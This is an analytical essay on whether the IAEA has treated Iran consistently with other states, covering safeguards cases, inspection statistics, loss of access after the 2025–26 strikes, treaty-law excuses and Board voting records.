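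Iran's refusal of inspections is self-defeating if its aim really is to bring Israel into the treaty. Israel says it cannot join while its neighbours break the rules, and in 2012 the United States listed full compliance among its conditions for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The longer inspectors cannot account for Iran's uranium, the better excuse Israel has to stay out of the treaty and the United States has to withhold support for the zone.

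Iran has damaged its case this way before. On 18 September 2009 its ambassador reminded the General Conference that a former Israeli prime minister had admitted that Israel had nuclear weapons, while Israel's diplomats denied it. He asked the Agency to send a mission to find out who was telling the truth and, noting its tight budget, offered to pay for it. Three days later Iran told the Agency for the first time that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

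## Were other states with undeclared nuclear work treated alike?

Testing Iran's claim of selective treatment requires comparing it with other NPT members that hid nuclear work. The IAEA Board dealt with four of them between 2004 and 2011: Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria. Israel and India never joined the treaty, so their cases cannot show whether the Board treats its members evenly.

Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who studies the Agency, compared the words its Director General used about each state with what the Board then did (*Proliferation Alert!*, 2015).

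| State | Director General's description | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | "Breach" of its obligations | Non-compliance, September 2005 | February 2006 |
| Libya | "Breach" of its obligations | Non-compliance, March 2004 | "For information purposes only" |
| South Korea | Failures to report, of "serious concern" | None | None |
| Egypt | Repeated failures to report, of "concern" | None | None |
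| Syria | "Very likely" built an undeclared reactor | Non-compliance, June 2011 | June 2011 |

The two states that avoided a finding were both American partners, but their hidden work also looked the least like a weapons programme. It is therefore hard to tell whether favouritism or sound judgement explains their treatment.

### South Korea

In early 2000, scientists at a state research institute in Daejeon, South Korea, used lasers to enrich uranium without telling the IAEA. They made about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The batch therefore contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one bomb.

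South Korea had hidden more than the laser work. In 1982 scientists in Seoul had dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study how to separate its plutonium. The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, while the planning figure for a bomb is 8 kilograms. Other laboratories made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. The Agency found reporting failures from 1982 to 2000. South Korea's government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments.

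South Korea later got credit for coming forward, and it did disclose its laser enrichment in August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It had been much less open before that. Inspectors found traces of plutonium in Seoul in 1997, but when the Agency raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating any. It admitted the plutonium experiment in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first. It also turned down two requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. When it later let inspectors in, it did not allow them to take samples, and it still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

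The two refusals broke no rule, because the Agency had asked for the visits as a voluntary measure. Iran defends some of its own refusals in the same way.

After August 2004 South Korea cooperated fully. Inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the dismantled equipment. The Board ended its discussion on 26 November, only 15 days after receiving the Director General's report, although the Agency was still checking several points, including how much uranium metal South Korea had made. That was hard to confirm because the laboratories no longer existed. The Board's chair called the reporting failures a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). Three years later the Agency concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

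### Egypt

The Egyptian case began when Agency staff read scientific publications about work Egypt had not reported. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used to make uranium metal), 3 kilograms of the metal, some thorium, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories, steps similar to those used to recover plutonium.

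Egypt said it had misunderstood the reporting rules for small quantities used in research. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's Director General and himself an Egyptian, blamed the failures on sloppiness and neglect. Egypt let inspectors in within weeks of the Agency's first approach and gave them more information over the following months. ElBaradei reported to the Board once, in February 2005, and the Board simply endorsed his report.

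That report did not mention that Egypt's atomic energy authority had told the Agency in 2004 it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research centre. Egypt suggested that contaminated shipping containers had brought them in. The Agency was still looking for the source of the particles when it announced that the earlier issues were no longer outstanding.

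### Libya and Syria

Libya had gone much further than either. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libyan officials then told the Agency that they had worked on enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. Libya had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which also supplied Iran, and had received about 1.7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

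Libya gave inspectors prompt access to every place they asked to see and handed most of its enrichment equipment to the United States. The Board still found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised the country's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Findlay writes that Libya, with the invasion of Iraq in mind, wanted an assurance that no Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack. The Council welcomed Libya's decision, and in the same month the United States stopped applying one of its main sanctions laws to the country.

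Syria cooperated very little. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Seven months later, the United States told the Agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The reactor had not started operating and contained no nuclear material. Syria said the building was for making missiles. It cleared away the ruins, allowed inspectors one visit in June 2008 and refused any more. The inspectors' samples contained processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs.

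In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. It relied on the Agency's "best assessment" that the building was a reactor and did not claim that Syria had diverted any material. The decision is a precedent against Najafi's argument that the Board needs proof of diversion. It also gives some support to Iran's complaint that the Board will act on a probability against a government that Western states dislike.

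### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil's 2004 dispute with the Agency concerned a plant it had declared, an enrichment plant it was completing at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let inspectors look behind them, arguing that it had developed the machines itself and needed to protect the design from industrial spies.

Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges by weighing the cylinders of uranium gas that enter and leave and measuring how enriched the gas is. The uranium-235 that goes in should equal the uranium-235 in the product and the waste, within measurement error. But this comparison is reliable only if the operator has no hidden pipe for adding or removing gas and cannot secretly reconnect the centrifuges to reach higher enrichment, so inspectors also need to see the pipework.

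Brazil and the inspectors reached a compromise in November 2004. Brazil showed them more of the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges but kept the machines themselves covered. A month earlier, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had said that the United States was not concerned about Brazil seeking nuclear weapons. No American official would have said that about Iran, and Brazil's friendlier relations with the United States probably made a compromise easier.

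Brazil's arrangement still doesn't support Iran's argument much, because Brazil withheld a design from inspectors but let them measure the uranium, while Iran is now keeping inspectors away from its uranium.

### Seriousness or alliances?

The Board's stated reason for treating South Korea leniently, that the quantities were small, doesn't clearly distinguish South Korea's case from Iran's. Goldschmidt writes that Iran's undeclared experiments had used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide and 30 kilograms of uranium metal. South Korea had made five times as much metal. Duration doesn't explain much either, since South Korea's failures spanned 18 years and Egypt's more than 20.

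Purpose and cooperation explain more of the difference in treatment. Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the Board when it ruled on Iran in 2005, compared the states reported to the Security Council. He found that all of them had done undeclared work related to bomb material and had kept nuclear material outside safeguards. In each case, inspectors had also found evidence of deliberate concealment and had grounds to suspect that the state wanted the ability to make weapons.

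South Korea and Egypt had done undeclared nuclear work and failed to report the material, but nothing showed that either wanted a bomb. Goldschmidt saw no military link or policy of concealment in either case, although he thought some of South Korea's early actions could look like attempts to hide past failures. Iran, by contrast, had been secretly building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. But Jenkins drew his list from decisions he had helped make, so it describes the Board's practice but doesn't prove it was fair.

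Politics clearly had some influence. Officials at the State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, and South Korea reportedly lobbied hard in Washington against a report to the Security Council. South Korea was also in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, where a formal finding would have embarrassed it. Goldschmidt believed such considerations played a dominant role. But the American government was divided. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, suggested that reporting the case would prove South Korea wasn't seeking weapons, though some observers suspected he really wanted a precedent to use against Iran.

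Iran benefited from political leniency as well. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had breached its obligations, in the same words he used about Libya three months later. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance then, because Iran had agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. It did so only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium. When the Board decided in November 2004 not to find South Korea in non-compliance, it had not yet made that finding about Iran either.

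Western governments were also slow to press Syria, and the Board took three years to act after it first heard of the reactor. ElBaradei suspected that those governments did not want to alienate a state they hoped to draw away from Iran.

Five cases are too few to separate the effect of alliances from that of how serious the undeclared work was. Differences in seriousness and cooperation can explain Iran's harsher treatment overall, and Libya, though an American adversary, avoided punishment by opening up. Alliances probably helped South Korea and Egypt avoid even a mild formal finding. Iran therefore has a fair complaint about those two decisions but a weaker one about its own case.

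### The argument over consistency

Goldschmidt headed the Agency's safeguards department when the South Korean and Egyptian cases reached the Board. He argues that both states were plainly in non-compliance, because failing for years to declare nuclear material is not a minor reporting mistake. He rejects the excuse that Egyptian scientists had published some of their work. If publication were enough, a state could run a secret programme, publish a few papers about it and later call its failure to declare the work an oversight.

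Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General says otherwise. He also wanted it to find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance retrospectively and inform the Security Council, without penalizing them. This would remove Iran's grounds for complaint by treating the other two states more strictly. He dismissed Iran's argument that the Board could not act because inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance", pointing out that they had not used it about Libya either.

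ElBaradei thought the outcome of the South Korean case vindicated his staff's view that the Board should weigh how serious a breach is before reporting it. Australia told the Board in November 2004 that not every breach of safeguards amounts to non-compliance. Findlay largely agrees, because every case has been different and a rigid rule could send trivial matters to the Security Council. He also objects to reopening two settled cases because that would amount to trying the same states twice.

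The Agency's lawyers also concluded, in November 2003, that the Board could decide whether to report to the Council even after finding non-compliance. That advice undermines the Quad's reading of "shall report", but the Agency never shared it with the Board, and the wording still favours the Quad.

Flexibility lets the Board reward cooperation, but it makes the Board's decisions harder to defend as impartial. The Board could have reduced this problem in November 2004 by reporting South Korea to the Security Council for information, as it had reported Libya eight months earlier. That would have recorded the breach with little harm to an ally. Findlay recommends this treatment for minor and corrected breaches, although he opposes Goldschmidt's automatic rule.

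### Iran's share of the inspections

In June 2026 Najafi claimed that Iran accounted for more than 72% of verification in states without an Additional Protocol. He also said that Iran used more than 56% of the Agency's "annual verification budget" but had only 3% of the world's nuclear facilities. He attributed the figures to the Agency's Safeguards Implementation Report for 2024. The three percentages are shares of different totals, though together they suggest an enormous imbalance.

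The 72% figure is a share of the work in states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The IAEA counted only 45 such states in 2024, and an old exemption for states with little or no nuclear material suspends most safeguards procedures in 14 of them. Most countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, are outside the group because they have a protocol. Iran was therefore bound to take up much of the inspectors' time within it.

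Najafi's 3% is Iran's share of facilities worldwide. Iran has 22 declared facilities, so the figure implies a world total of about 733 (22 ÷ 0.03). Najafi seems to have left out the many small places, such as university laboratories, that the IAEA also inspects. In 2024 the IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,380 facilities and locations of all kinds. Iran has 23 sites on that wider count, or about 1.7%, so Najafi could have used a smaller number.

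Najafi's wording implies that the 56% is a share of everything the Agency spends on verification, which is hard to believe. If Iran's 23 sites used 56% of the money and the other 1,357 or so shared 44%, each Iranian site would cost about 75 times as much as the average site elsewhere. The figure is more likely a share of spending on the same 45 states. The full Safeguards Implementation Report goes only to the Agency's member states, and Findlay has urged the Agency to publish it.

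Comparing 72% with 3% suggests that Iran gets 24 times its fair share of inspections. That would be true only if the Agency did all its work in the 45 states and none anywhere else. A fairer measure first converts the 72% into a share of the world total:

Iran's share of all verification = 0.72 × the 45 states' share of all verification

If the 45 states accounted for a fifth of the Agency's work, Iran's share would be 14.4% (0.72 × 0.2), nearly five times its 3% share of facilities. The fifth is only an illustration, but Iran's share of the work would exceed 3% as long as the group accounted for more than about 4.2% of it (0.03 ÷ 0.72). The group almost certainly did, so Najafi is right that Iran received more inspection per facility than the average state.

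Counting facilities is a poor test of fairness, though, because some need much more checking than others. Iran's 1974 agreement lets inspectors spend up to 50 days a year at a reactor. Before the June 2025 war, Iran was enriching to 60% at two plants, Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz. Their combined ceiling was at least 900 days a year, as much as for 18 reactors. The same rule applies to American allies. Findlay wrote in 2015 that only Japan had received more inspections than Iran in recent years.

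Iran also faces more inspection because it has no protocol. The Agency can inspect declared plants less often and less intensively in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material. It applied this lighter system in 70 states in 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). Most US allies were on the list, but so was Cuba, which has been under US sanctions for decades. Iran may decline the protocol, but it can't then fairly call all the extra inspections discrimination.

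These figures were out of date by the time Najafi cited them. The Agency has carried out almost no safeguards work in Iran since the second war began on 28 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

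## Can a state refuse inspectors after its sites are bombed?

Inspections in Iran stopped in stages. The order of events shows which interruptions were due to the attacks and which were Iran's choice.

### How inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing the next day. Foreign Minister Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded site. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA had stopped inspections, with Iran's agreement, when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In September it reported that the strikes had affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven facilities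 containing nuclear material.

On 2 July President Pezeshkian signed the law suspending cooperation. The suspension lasts until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met. In August Iran sent the Agency a draft of a new arrangement, under which the Agency would have to request each visit to an undamaged site separately. Iran would report on the damaged sites within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate what came next. The Agency insisted on staying within the 1974 agreement. Despite the law, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August.

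Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September that covered every declared facility. The IAEA would give notice and inspect undamaged facilities as usual. For damaged ones, Iran would first send a report on the buildings and the nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". Iran did not send that report, and it was slow to allow inspections of the undamaged facilities. It initially turned inspectors away from most of those they had asked to see in Tehran and Isfahan. By mid-November, inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA, but Iran had told the agency that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council.

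The Board passed the Quad's resolution demanding information and access on 20 November, and Iran formally ended the Cairo understanding the same day. Iran International's *Iran says IAEA vote nullified inspections deal with UN watchdog* quotes Araghchi's complaint that the sponsors had disregarded Iran's "goodwill". But the Arms Control Association points out that Iran had called the deal void before the vote, without formally telling the Agency. Ending the deal made little difference at the undamaged sites. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited all of them at least once except Karun, a power plant in early construction that contains no nuclear material (IAEA, 2026).

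The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the Agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Its inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. Najafi told the Board that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad later that month, but that the Americans broke it within weeks and resumed their attacks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi reported in September that since his June report the Agency had received no information about Iran's declared facilities or material and had carried out no inspections there. That week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 12 September, three days after the Board voted to report Iran.

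### Danger, rubble and missing procedures

Iran's fear of another attack was reasonable. On 2 February 2026, 26 days before the second war began, Iran told the Agency that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to Grossi's report, he replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of "perceived threats".

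But danger doesn't explain which sites Iran opened to inspectors. In the eight months between the two wars, it eventually let them into nearly every undamaged facility and none of the damaged ones. It also let them into Bushehr in June 2026, after reporting four attacks on that site in March and April.

The damage also makes the sites harder to inspect. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble or in blocked tunnels, perhaps near unexploded bombs. Much of it was uranium hexafluoride, which gives off toxic hydrogen fluoride when it meets moist air. Iran can't show inspectors material that it can't reach. The Agency has some relevant experience from 1991, when its inspectors worked at Iraq's bombed Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the highly enriched uranium that Iraq had declared. But they went in after a ceasefire, under a Security Council order that Iraq was in no position to refuse.

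Australia, Canada and New Zealand told the Board in November 2025 that the Agency had the expertise to verify the damaged sites safely, but that Iran had to report on them first (Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna). The missing report is the weakest part of Iran's case, because Iran could list what was in the damaged buildings before the attack, what has been moved and what is now out of reach without sending anyone inside. The Agency also offered to go to the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran to examine the design of the new Isfahan enrichment plant, but Iran did not take up the offer.

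Iran also says that no procedure exists for inspecting bombed sites. In August 2026 Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out inspecting them until there was an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The Agency had no such protocol ready, and the Cairo understanding left the method for each facility to later technical talks. But Iran had cancelled that understanding nine months earlier, and the talks could not start until Iran sent the report it had promised.

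### Did Agency information reach Israel?

Iran fears that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose targets. In June 2025 Iranian state media went further, claiming that the Agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. They cited documents that they said Iran had obtained from Israel. No independent body has confirmed the accusation.

The Agency has admitted one relevant lapse. After an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages describing the plant's design to Vienna instead of leaving them in the Agency's office at the site. The Agency expressed regret and returned them on 26 May. It said the pages described parts of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors, which the Agency called unjustified.

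Iran's suspicion is understandable, because American bombers struck Fordow less than four weeks after the pages came back. But the incident is evidence of carelessness, and nothing published shows that anyone passed the pages on. American intelligence had been studying Fordow since before 2009, when Western leaders made the site public.

Information has clearly passed from Israel to the Agency, and Iran complained about this in its *Explanatory Note* on an earlier Agency report. But this doesn't show that the Agency gives Israel anything in return.

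Iran's fear would be reasonable even without a leak. Article 5 of its safeguards agreement bars the Agency from passing what it learns to other states, but lets it give specific information to the Board. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and to send the same reports to the Security Council. The United States sits on both bodies, so if Iran told the Agency where its surviving uranium was, a government that had just bombed it could find out through official channels. Confidential reports also reach journalists quickly. The Associated Press saw the November 2026 report the day the Agency circulated it.

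The Board could reduce this risk by asking Grossi for totals and letting the inspectors keep the locations to themselves. Iran would have a stronger case if it offered access on that condition.

### What the law excuses

When Najafi called access "materially impossible", he used the language of *force majeure*, a general excuse in international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defined it in 2001 as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond a state's control, that makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state does not act wrongfully by failing to meet the obligation while the impossibility lasts.

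*Force majeure* is a narrow excuse. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal ruled in a dispute between France and New Zealand that it does not apply when an obligation has merely become harder or more burdensome. A state cannot use it if its own conduct produced the situation, and must resume its obligations once the obstacle is gone. Iran can probably show that its conduct did not produce the situation, because the Board's finding of non-compliance did not authorise anyone to bomb Iran. *Force majeure* could therefore excuse Iran from taking inspectors into a collapsed tunnel, or to any site during air strikes, but it would not excuse Iran from sending a report or admitting inspectors to an intact laboratory during a lull.

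Najafi also relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That convention covers treaties between states, and Iran's agreement is with the Agency, but a 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations contains nearly identical rules.

Article 61 applies when something indispensable to carrying out a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. The strikes may have destroyed Iran's centrifuge halls, but safeguards exist to account for nuclear material, and the Agency believes much of Iran's uranium survived.

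Under Article 62, a state may invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change has radically transformed its remaining obligations. Iran has a reasonable argument on the first condition, because few states would have accepted inspections if they had expected one of the treaty's main sponsors to bomb the inspected sites. The second condition is harder to meet, because Iran still has the same duties to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors as it did in 1974.

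The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1997, when Hungary tried to get out of a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. One of its reasons was that the treaty already gave the parties ways to adjust the project. Iran's safeguards agreement has such provisions too. A commentary in Iran Daily argues that the Agency's standard agreement assumes normal conditions rather than war, but the commentary also mentions Article 68, which deals with abnormal conditions. Article 68 requires Iran to send a special report if it suspects a loss of nuclear material, or if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible. A bomb that breaks open a storage site could cause either. The International Law Commission also concluded in 2011 that war does not automatically suspend a treaty.

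Iran's law suspending cooperation with the Agency does not entitle it to refuse inspectors either. A state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty, so a decision by the Supreme National Security Council cannot change Iran's obligations to the Agency.

Grossi overstates when he says that the agreement cannot be suspended "under any circumstances". Najafi is right that treaty law's general rules on impossibility also apply to safeguards agreements. He is also right that the Agency was the first to stop inspecting. But the Agency chose not to use its right of access for a time, and that did not release Iran from its duty to provide access when inspectors were ready to return.

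Iran also argued in February that normal safeguards would conflict with its "essential security considerations". Its safeguards agreement has no exception for these, whereas the US agreement with the Agency lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. This difference follows from the treaty's separate rules for nuclear-weapon states and other members, but it is awkward for the United States because it has bombed Iran.

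### Waiting for safety or for a statement

A delay for safety should cover only dangerous places and end when the danger does. Iran has set several conditions for opening the bombed sites, and only some are about safety.

| Iran's condition | Who could meet it | Would it make a visit safer? |
|---|---|---|
| An end to threats of attack | The United States and Israel | Yes |
| An agreed procedure for bombed sites | Iran and the Agency | Yes |
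| Condemnation of the strikes | The Board or Grossi | No |
| A final agreement and steps to lift sanctions | Mainly the United States and Iran | Only if it also ended the fighting |

In November 2026 Iran applied even the first condition too broadly when it told the Agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening more attacks. Threats are a good reason to keep inspectors away from Natanz, but officials can discuss procedures safely in Vienna, as they did in August 2025. Iran did repeat its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, and the Agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for a return.

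Eslami set the third condition on 29 November, demanding that the Agency condemn the strikes before asking for access. Webindia123's *IAEA cannot demand inspections of Iranian nuclear sites without condemning US-Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Iranian state television, reports that Tehran will discuss inspections of the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement, after the United States takes practical steps to lift sanctions.

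These last two conditions make access a bargaining chip. If the bombing stopped for good and the Board still refused to condemn it, Eslami's rule would keep inspectors from seeing the uranium indefinitely, and no rule on impossibility covers that. A new condemnation would hardly make the sites safer, since Iran itself told the Board in June that Israel had repeatedly defied the Security Council's 1981 demand to refrain from such attacks.

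Eslami's demand is still reasonable in itself. Iran proposed the General Conference's resolutions of 1985 and 1990 against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, and to meet the demand the Board would only have to apply their principle to this case. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song’s Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, Li (2026) set out China's view that the two rounds of strikes are the fundamental reason why Iran's cooperation has not returned to normal. That is largely true of the damaged sites, but Iran could hold this view and still send its report.

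### Why the world condemned the attack of 1981

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Sigvard Eklund, then the Agency's Director General, told the Board that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system too, and the Board condemned Israel on 12 June. A week later the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the attack, called on Israel not to repeat it, and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

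Neither body has condemned the strikes on Iran. The biggest difference is that Israel acted alone in 1981, so the United States could vote to condemn it after making sure the resolution contained no sanctions. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any Council resolution. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft in June 2025 that called for a ceasefire, but it had no chance of passing.

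European interests had changed as well. France had built Osirak, and a French technician died in the raid. In 2025, France, Britain and Germany were working with the United States to pressure Iran.

Iraq also had a better reputation with the Agency. In Resolution 487 the Council noted that safeguards had worked satisfactorily there, whereas the Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before Israel attacked. This helps explain why governments were reluctant to defend Iran, but it doesn't justify their silence, because the General Conference's principle makes no exception for states that breach safeguards. Iraq's reputation also proved undeserved, since inspectors later missed its secret weapons programme.

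American pressure limited the response even in 1981. Iran says that American threats to cut the Agency's budget stopped the General Conference from suspending Israel's membership. When the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982, the United States walked out and stayed away from the Agency's work for several months. It still provides about a quarter of the Agency's regular budget.

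Iran has also hinted that Grossi had a personal motive, pointing out in June 2026 that he was a candidate for UN Secretary-General. The United States could veto any candidate for that post, so he had a reason not to offend it, but there is no evidence that this affected what he said. When the second war began, he cited the resolutions against attacks on nuclear facilities and urged "all parties" to show restraint (IAEA, 2026).

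In March 2022 the Board deplored Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear facilities over Russia's objections. It could have deplored the strikes on Iran too, since no member, including the United States, has a veto there, but too few members wanted to criticise the United States. Iran's charge of double standards is justified on this point.

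## How much support Iran won, measured by votes

Many governments have sympathised with Iran in speeches and joint statements, but few have voted in its favour. Since 2005, the IAEA Board has passed every resolution criticising Iran that came to a vote. The share of the Board's Non-Aligned Movement members supporting those resolutions has ranged from about a fifth to nearly four fifths.

### Fourteen votes at the Board

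The Board votes behind closed doors, so the names below come mostly from diplomats. When a vote count totals fewer than 35, the missing members were absent or had lost their vote because they owed the Agency money.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Non-aligned members for | Non-aligned members against | Non-aligned members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22-1-12 | Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru, Singapore | Venezuela | Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam, Yemen |
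| February 2006 | 27-3-5 | Colombia, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, India, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Yemen | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
| November 2009 | 25-3-6 | Burkina Faso, Cameroon, India, Kenya, Mongolia, Peru | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela | Afghanistan, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa |
| November 2011 | 32-2-1 | Chile, Egypt, India, Jordan, Niger, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Tanzania, Tunisia, United Arab Emirates | Cuba, Ecuador | Indonesia |
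| September 2012 | 31-1-3 | Chile, India, Indonesia, Jordan, Niger, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Tanzania, United Arab Emirates | Cuba | Ecuador, Egypt, Tunisia |
| June 2020 | 25-2-7 | Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Panama, Saudi Arabia | None | Azerbaijan, India, Mongolia, Niger, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand |
| June 2022 | 30-2-3 | Burundi, Colombia, Egypt, Guatemala, Malaysia, Peru, Senegal, South Africa, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | None | India, Libya, Pakistan |
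| November 2022 | 26-2-5 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| June 2024 | 20-2-12 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| November 2024 | 19-3-12 | Unknown | Burkina Faso | Unknown |
| June 2025 | 19-3-11 | Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco | Burkina Faso | Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand |
| November 2025 | 19-3-12 | At least 2 | Niger | At most 12 |
| June 2026 | 21-3-10 | At least 4 | Niger | At most 10 |
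| September 2026 | 23-3-8 | At least 6, including Chile and Peru | Niger | At most 8 |

The "at least" figures are calculated. Sixteen members of the Board for September 2025 to September 2026 belonged to the Movement. Five of them were newly elected (IAEA, 2025): Chile, Jordan, Niger, Peru and the Philippines. The other eleven were Colombia, Egypt, Ghana, India, Morocco, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand, Togo and Venezuela.

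In September 2026 Niger voted against the resolution, and one member did not vote because it was in arrears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The member in arrears was probably Venezuela, which Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* named as the state reportedly excluded in June. That leaves 14 non-aligned members, and since only eight governments abstained, at least six of the 14 must have voted for the resolution.

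About a third of the Board changes every year, so percentages are more reliable than totals for comparing votes. In September 2005, 36% of the non-aligned members (5 of 14) voted for the resolution. The share was 50% in February 2006, 46% in 2009, 79% in 2011 and 77% in June 2022. It was 21% in June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran, and had risen to at least 38% by September 2026.

Rotation explains only part of the fall after 2022, since Egypt and South Africa both voted for the June 2022 resolution and then abstained in June 2025. Most of the change had happened by June 2024, when 12 governments abstained, up from five in November 2022, according to *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) on the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer website. Nobody had bombed Iran's nuclear sites by then, so the attacks cannot explain that change.

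The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, probably made many governments less willing to side with the United States in a Middle Eastern dispute. The sponsors also brought their June 2024 resolution to a vote at an awkward time, 17 days after Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, died in a helicopter crash. Iran and seven allies complained about the timing in a joint statement. The war and the timing are both plausible explanations, but there is little direct evidence for either.

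Few non-aligned governments have voted against the resolutions, and never more than three on any one of them. Since 2020 only Burkina Faso and Niger have done so. Both have military governments that broke with France and moved closer to Russia, and their votes may reflect that realignment more than any view about safeguards. Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe joined Iran's 2024 statement, but of these seven allies only China and Russia voted against the resolution.

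The biggest change in Iran's favour is that Russia and China, which voted for the resolutions of February 2006, 2009, 2011 and 2012, have voted against every one since 2020. Among the Board's other members, support for reporting Iran to the Security Council was similar in February 2006, when 25 voted in favour, and September 2026, when 23 did.

Iran's complaint about Israel could even work against Iran, as Egypt's vote in February 2006 shows. Egypt took the complaint seriously enough to bargain over it, and voted to report Iran after the sponsors added a line connecting the Iranian case with the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had resisted the line because it pointed to Israel.

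### Why India voted against Iran

India was the most surprising supporter of the 2005 and 2006 resolutions. It was a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, had good relations with Iran and had itself refused to join the NPT. Explaining its September 2005 vote, India said that a finding of non-compliance was not justified, although it had just voted for a resolution containing one. It argued that the text kept the case at the Agency for the time being and left room for talks.

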